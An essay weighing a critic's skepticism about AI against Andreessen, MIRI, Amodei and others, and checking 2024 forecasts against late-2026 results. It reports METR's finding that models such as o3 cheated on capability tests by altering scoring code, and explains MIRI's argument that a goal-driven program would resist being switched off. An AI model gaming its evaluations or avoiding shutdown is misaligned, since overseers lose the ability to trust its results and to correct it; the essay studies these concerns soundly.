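Bostrom's scenario has a superior being and a possible end of the world, but no chosen people, no final justice and nothing to look forward to. According to an essay published by Just Tech, a programme of the Social Science Research Council, in many AI stories upheaval is a necessary step towards a new Eden. Religious apocalypses often follow the same pattern, with salvation coming after disaster, whereas Bostrom's scenario ends with the disaster.

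The comparison is stronger when the same person holds both the hope and the fear. Many people who worry about superintelligence also think a safe version could bring enormous benefits, and a choice between paradise and extinction sounds like one between heaven and hell. But the outcome with AI depends on how well engineers do their work rather than on whether people have been good.

### The charge of being a cult

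Outside universities, the comparison with religion is mostly an insult. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, says concern about AI risk has "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". He supports this by copying Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adding notes in brackets. In these notes, the coming transformation of society is the arrival of AI, the believers' reward is at least to have been right, and the "new, purified world" is one with bans on AI. The last note fits the definition poorly, since a ban would be an attempt to prevent the transformation.

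The writer Alan Jacobs annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay. Like Andreessen, he doesn't believe that AI will kill everyone, but he points out that calling this belief a cult doesn't answer whether it is true. He also notices that Andreessen treats AI as mere code when discussing its dangers, yet promises every child an infinitely patient, compassionate and knowledgeable AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". Andreessen's essay could also be read as millenarian because of promises like this.

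Others have also likened Silicon Valley's beliefs to religion. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project site describes Andreessen's later manifesto as "a religious catechism" because of its repeated "We believe". Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* accuses powerful people in Silicon Valley of promoting a new-age religion in which humanity is only a transitional species. Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve everything. He may be right that both help to sell AI, but that wouldn't make the warnings false.

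The web developer Maciej Cegłowski offers more arguments against the fear of AI. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) drew new attention to a talk in which he calls that fear "Religion 2.0". Cegłowski also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can simply be increased, and says that even Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. That objection does not depend on whether the people he criticises resemble a religious movement.

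### Whether the resemblance matters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligence, answered Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response accepts that people have often expected the world to be transformed and have usually been wrong, and that an idea's strangeness is some evidence against it. But it says that once somebody has given an argument, the argument deserves more weight than first impressions. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost. Medicine promises to heal the sick, as religion does, and often succeeds.

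This is a good reply to the claim that a religious pattern makes a belief false, but it is less effective against the more modest claim that the number of believers is weaker evidence than it seems. If people are drawn to stories about the end of the world, some will believe that AI is dangerous whether or not the evidence is good. MIRI also lists well-known AI researchers, including Hinton, to show that the concern is respectable. A shared bias would weaken that list as evidence, but it would not affect the steps of Bostrom's argument.

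*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* takes the modest position, suggesting that hidden religious narratives have led the philosopher Toby Ord to exaggerate the danger of AI compared with that of climate change. It compares the claims of AI researchers with those of evangelical Christians and climate scientists. Climate scientists are a useful comparison because they also warn of catastrophe and people judge them by their measurements. Geraci wants the religious ideas made explicit because they influence research funding and public debate "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions".

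Another objection is that machines do not want anything. Andreessen writes that AI has no goals and will not kill anyone "because it's not alive", any more than a toaster will. Alang does not go so far, but he puts great weight on AI's lack of will and desire. MIRI replies that a machine can pursue a goal without having human feelings about it. A chess program, for example, will take an undefended queen without longing to win. Similarly, a program that ranks plans by how many paperclips it expects them to produce will choose building a paperclip factory over writing poetry. With almost any goal, a program will also expect to achieve more if it keeps running, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

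Such a system would not need a body either. MIRI points out that anyone with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers and hire people to do physical work. Robin Zebrowski may be right that having a body shapes how people think, but a system could think very differently from people and still be dangerous.

MIRI's reply depends on AI systems pursuing goals persistently, and MIRI admits that people do not generally pursue only one goal. Developers might be able to build systems that carry out limited tasks and then stop. MIRI worries that companies will make more money from systems with wider abilities, and that telling a machine to maximise something is easier than telling it when it has done enough. The chatbots Alang used in early 2024 mostly answered a question and waited for the next one, so they gave him little reason to share this worry.

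AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now provide better evidence. The evaluation organisation METR reported in June 2025 that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, had cheated on tests of their abilities, for instance by altering the code that scored them. Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis the worriers had, and researchers can test whether agents will break rules to reach a goal. The cheating did not require anyone to regard the models as an authority, so Alang's theory of misplaced faith does not explain it. It is still far less serious than human extinction, and it does not show that superintelligence would behave the same way.

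## Whether more intelligence would solve political problems

Alang's second argument would hold even if a superintelligent machine were safe and always told the truth. He writes that people who expect such a machine to fix the world imagine that the ability to solve problems has "a dial that can simply be turned up and up". He thinks more intelligence would do little for the problems that matter most, such as climate change and Canada's housing and toxic drug crises, which persist because of money, entrenched interests and a lack of political will. People already know, for example, that more and cheaper homes reduce homelessness. He says that progress ultimately depends on people, who are "what holds everything back".

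### The visit to Microsoft

In March 2024 Microsoft brought journalists from around the world to its headquarters near Seattle for an "Innovation Campus Tour". Alang describes two days of talks, demonstrations and meals, and a hotel that writers can seldom afford. Seth Juarez, who manages work on the company's AI platforms, compared the arrival of AI to moving from a shovel to a tractor and said it would "level up humanity".

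Alang was impressed when Saqib Shaikh, who is blind, presented Seeing AI, an app that names the objects in front of a camera, such as a red soda can on a green desk. He was also hopeful about using AI to preserve dying languages, scan for tumours and decide where to send help after a disaster. But AI seemed best at office work, including reconciling financial statements, summarising meetings and sorting email. He concluded that it would "intensify and solidify the structure of the present", and that any time it saved would fill up with more work.

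Microsoft sells software to offices, so its demonstrations were likely to feature meetings and email. They are better evidence of what companies wanted to buy in early 2024 than of what AI could do. The prediction about work has since gained some support. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists put most of that time into more research, though they may welcome the extra work more than an accountant would welcome more statements to reconcile.

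Seeing AI helps people without requiring any political change. A blind person can install it and find out what is on the desk, but it will not make an employer more willing to hire them. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) warn that even when a need is real and unmet, an AI product may not meet it, and the benefit may not outweigh the drawbacks. Seeing AI meets the need to identify objects, but it would not remedy discrimination.

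### Solar power in India

After a panel on AI research, Microsoft offered the journalists a book called *AI for Good*. One project in it used machine learning to predict the best places for solar panels in India. Alang found this encouraging, but he objects that a lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle to solar power there. He also names resources, will, entrenched interests and money.

A program of this kind might combine maps of sunshine, land use and power lines, then rank possible sites for solar panels. A developer would still have to acquire the land, borrow the money, connect the panels to the grid and find a buyer for the electricity. Somebody can refuse at each step, perhaps for good reason. A farmer may want to keep a field, and a coal company may want to keep its customers, however accurate the ranking is.

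Alang gives no figures for Indian solar power and names no project that stalled, so the example illustrates his argument but doesn't prove it. He also concludes too quickly that more intelligence won't help with problems that ignorance didn't cause. An invention may still make such a problem easier to solve. If research halved the cost of panels and batteries, banks might finance projects they now turn down, and governments would need to spend less on subsidies. Technology can change a political problem in this way by reducing what somebody has to give up. It would help less with housing where neighbours can block new homes however cheap they are to build.

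### Solutionism and Andreessen's manifesto

Alang calls the belief that more intelligence would solve political problems "tech solutionism", a term he credits to Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian writer and critic of the technology industry. It means treating social and political problems as puzzles that technology can solve. Two dangers are that people will expect a tool to remove obstacles it cannot affect, and that they will define the problem to suit the tool. Alang's remarks on self-driving cars illustrate the second danger. Engineers can find out whether AI can drive a car, but society has to decide whether to allow such cars on the road and whether it would rather have fewer cars.

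Alang's main example of a solutionist is Marc Andreessen, who writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology". Andreessen's examples include the Green Revolution for starvation, electric lighting for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and wants intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until people "drive them both to infinity". This is very close to the belief that Alang describes.

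Andreessen says his outlook is not utopian and is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) rejected both statements a day later in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's account of nuclear power supports Meyer on politics. Andreessen considers nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for clean energy and recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, which the United States did not build. By his account, the technology was available, but bad ideas stopped people from using it. His list of enemies includes bureaucracy and "vetocracy", a system in which too many people can block a decision.

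Andreessen and Alang therefore agree that politics can stop a working technology from being used. They disagree about whether the people who block it are protecting anything worthwhile, and a more intelligent machine would not settle that by itself.

Alang also draws on the historian Rick Perlstein's account of a dinner at Andreessen's house in California. As Alang tells it, the guests opposed any constraint on technology. When Perlstein described the experience to a colleague, the colleague recalled a student who thought better computers would soon solve all the old problems historians worry about.

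Perlstein's own account is less useful to the argument. The dinner was a 2017 book club meeting to discuss his book *Nixonland*, six years before the manifesto, and he does not mention AI. The guests were furious with Senator Elizabeth Warren for obstructing "innovation in the banking sector", which fits what Alang says about their dislike of regulation. But the comparison with the student was about one other guest, not Andreessen or the whole group. That guest seemed to see politics as a collection of engineering problems. Perlstein also admits he remembers little of the discussion. The manifesto is much better evidence of what Andreessen believes.

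### Amodei's case for more intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a more careful case for optimism, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He asks where extra intelligence stops helping, the question Alang thinks technologists ignore. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

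To work out what this country could achieve, Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding a little more of something. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. More intelligence will similarly achieve little when something else is in short supply. He names five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
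- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set limits that no amount of intelligence can remove.

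The fourth limit covers most of Alang's argument. Unlike Alang, Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits over time. One of his examples is malaria, which has to be treated each time a patient catches it, so a health service must keep reaching the same people. A single-dose vaccine would demand much less of a poor country's government. Amodei also hopes that research with AI will make action on climate change cheap enough to answer many of the objections, though he says technology is not the only obstacle.

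Amodei is less confident about politics than about medicine. He expects corruption and weak institutions to slow economic development. He thinks it reasonable to hope that about half of AI's health benefits will reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will naturally favour democracy and peace, because both sides in a conflict can use it. AI may also give dictators better propaganda and surveillance.

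However, Alang overlooks Amodei's point that political skill is partly a kind of intelligence. Amodei mentions Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia and wrote about how to break a dictator's psychological hold over people. An AI with similar skills might help dissidents elsewhere. Amodei also attributes the rapid growth of several East Asian economies to good decisions by their planners. By the same reasoning, a clever negotiator might find a deal that gets homes built where ordinary politicians have failed. But opponents of new housing could use an equally clever negotiator, and if two groups want incompatible things, no negotiator can fully satisfy both.

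On the blog Continuations, Albert Wenger writes that Amodei's essay shows "a deep longing for a submission to gods". He cites its title, its closing reference to "transcendent beauty" and its discussion of novels in which benevolent machines rule. The language invites this reading, but Amodei warns against seeing technological goals "in essentially religious terms", and his list of limits suggests that he does not see AI as all-powerful.

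### Institutions as a starting point

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept much of what both Alang and Amodei say. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will determine how fast this happens. They link to Amodei's essay as an example of the opposing view, that superintelligence will sweep aside the obstacles people and organisations present. This is a little unfair, since he discusses those obstacles at length. He and they mainly disagree about how quickly the obstacles will be overcome.

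Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. Alang likewise thinks AI could change the world but is overhyped.

Another of their criticisms applies to Alang. When somebody predicts that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but consider this only the "starting point" of the analysis. The next question is whether regulators can make trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. Alang identifies human beings as the obstacle to solar power in India, but does not consider which institutions could change or whether AI could help them do so.

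This omission could have political consequences. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has mostly refused to take AI seriously and has ceded the debate to the right. Alang does take it seriously. But if he is right that politics determines who benefits from a technology, his readers have good reason to take part in decisions about AI even if they dislike the hype.

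### The forecasts two and a half years later

Alang made several claims about what AI could do in 2024 and what would happen next. Some of his predictions are for ten or twenty years later.

| Alang's claim | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI will probably produce "fascinating, useful results" in science | Supported |
| Its promise lies in handling very large sets of data | Overtaken by the results in mathematics |
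| Its other uses are more ordinary, "at least for now" | Supported for everyday use |
| AI prose is "lifeless and generic" | Too early to judge as a lasting limit |
| Factual errors and bias will probably remain unsolved | Too early to judge, but true so far |
| Life will go on "only slightly differently" | Too early to judge |

The most famous scientific result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely connected to the prime numbers. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released the proof, made with Claude, on 20 November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The Lean community verified it the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*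 (2026) quotes the community's "full confidence" that it is correct.

Alang was right to expect impressive results, but he expected them from programs that recognise patterns in biology and physics data. A proof is a chain of reasoning, and finding one takes more than sorting through data. The Riemann proof also doesn't require the misplaced trust he worries about, because mathematicians can rely on Lean to check Claude's work instead of treating Claude as an authority. But they don't yet understand the argument. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it.

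More intelligence helps most in mathematics. A proof needs nobody's permission, and a computer can check it easily. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical subjects may speed up first for this reason. Laboratory science is slower. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

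Hall contrasts a proof with a prediction about what a protein does, and somebody has to test the prediction in a living system. The biomedical data scientist James Zou told him that laboratories can automate some chemistry experiments, but that animal work is much harder. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes experimental validation as expensive and slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

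Alang's contrast between computing power and political will does not fully account for these delays. An experiment on mice takes months even with full political support. Amodei's point about the speed of the outside world explains this better, although politics still affects who pays for laboratories and how regulators approve drugs.

Even in science, much of the use of AI is for ordinary tasks. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. This supports what Alang saw at Microsoft, but the number of messages is a poor measure of their importance, since a single proof may matter more than thousands of summaries.

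### Factual errors

Alang expected "hallucinations", false statements that chatbots present as fact, to persist beyond the next decade or two. They still take up people's time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. These figures reflect caution as well as error, so they don't measure how often the systems are wrong. Error rates also depend on the questions people ask and on whether a chatbot can look things up.

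The Riemann proof suggests another way to deal with the problem, which is to let a model make mistakes and catch them with a reliable check. Formal rules make such a check possible in mathematics, but they could not have corrected ChatGPT's biography of Alang; someone would have had to look up where he was born.

AI can also find people's mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft, written without AI, in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours.

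### Writing and human authorship

Alang suspects that AI prose is lifeless because chatbots can use language without thinking or feeling. If he is right, any future model that lacks feelings should also write lifeless prose. But he also says that in ten or twenty years AI may "finally write a decent essay". The two claims are compatible only if an essay can be both decent and lifeless, or if AI acquires something like feelings.

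In a fair test of quality, readers would compare texts without knowing who wrote them. Alang knew that ChatGPT had written the story about Nimbus the cloud, which could have raised or lowered his opinion of it. The kind of writing matters too. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by AI agents, but the reviewers were judging the research as well as the prose, so a program whose papers were rejected could still write a good children's story.

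"We crave things made by humans", Alang writes, because people care what others feel about being a person with a body in the world. His argument about art does not depend on the quality of the work. A blind comparison cannot test it, because it hides whether a person made the work, which is what he says readers value. A better experiment would give everyone the same text but tell half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that a program did. If the second group valued it less, that would support Alang's argument even if both groups thought the writing was excellent.

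Alang is probably right about some kinds of writing. A condolence letter means less to someone who learns that a chatbot wrote it, even if it is well written. Few people would feel the same about a travel itinerary, and a five-year-old may not care who wrote a story about a cloud.

Alang's claim also covers only what AI can do "on its own". The illustration for his essay in The Walrus combines twenty images that Marian Bantjes chose from the hundreds she made with Midjourney over several sessions. A reader who admires the illustration could still be responding to her choices.

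### Daily life

Alang ends by imagining himself out walking in ten or twenty years, with an AI assistant whispering in his ear. The pavement is still cracked and the traffic is still bad, even if the cars drive themselves. The suggestion that life will have changed little is too vague to test as it stands. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not improve the traffic, and a cure for most cancers might not either, but few people would say such a cure had changed life only slightly.

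Amodei's forecast is more specific. He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and that within five to ten years it could cure most mental illness and leave poor countries healthier than rich ones were in 2024. If such AI arrives soon, the mid-2030s would be a good time to compare the two predictions.
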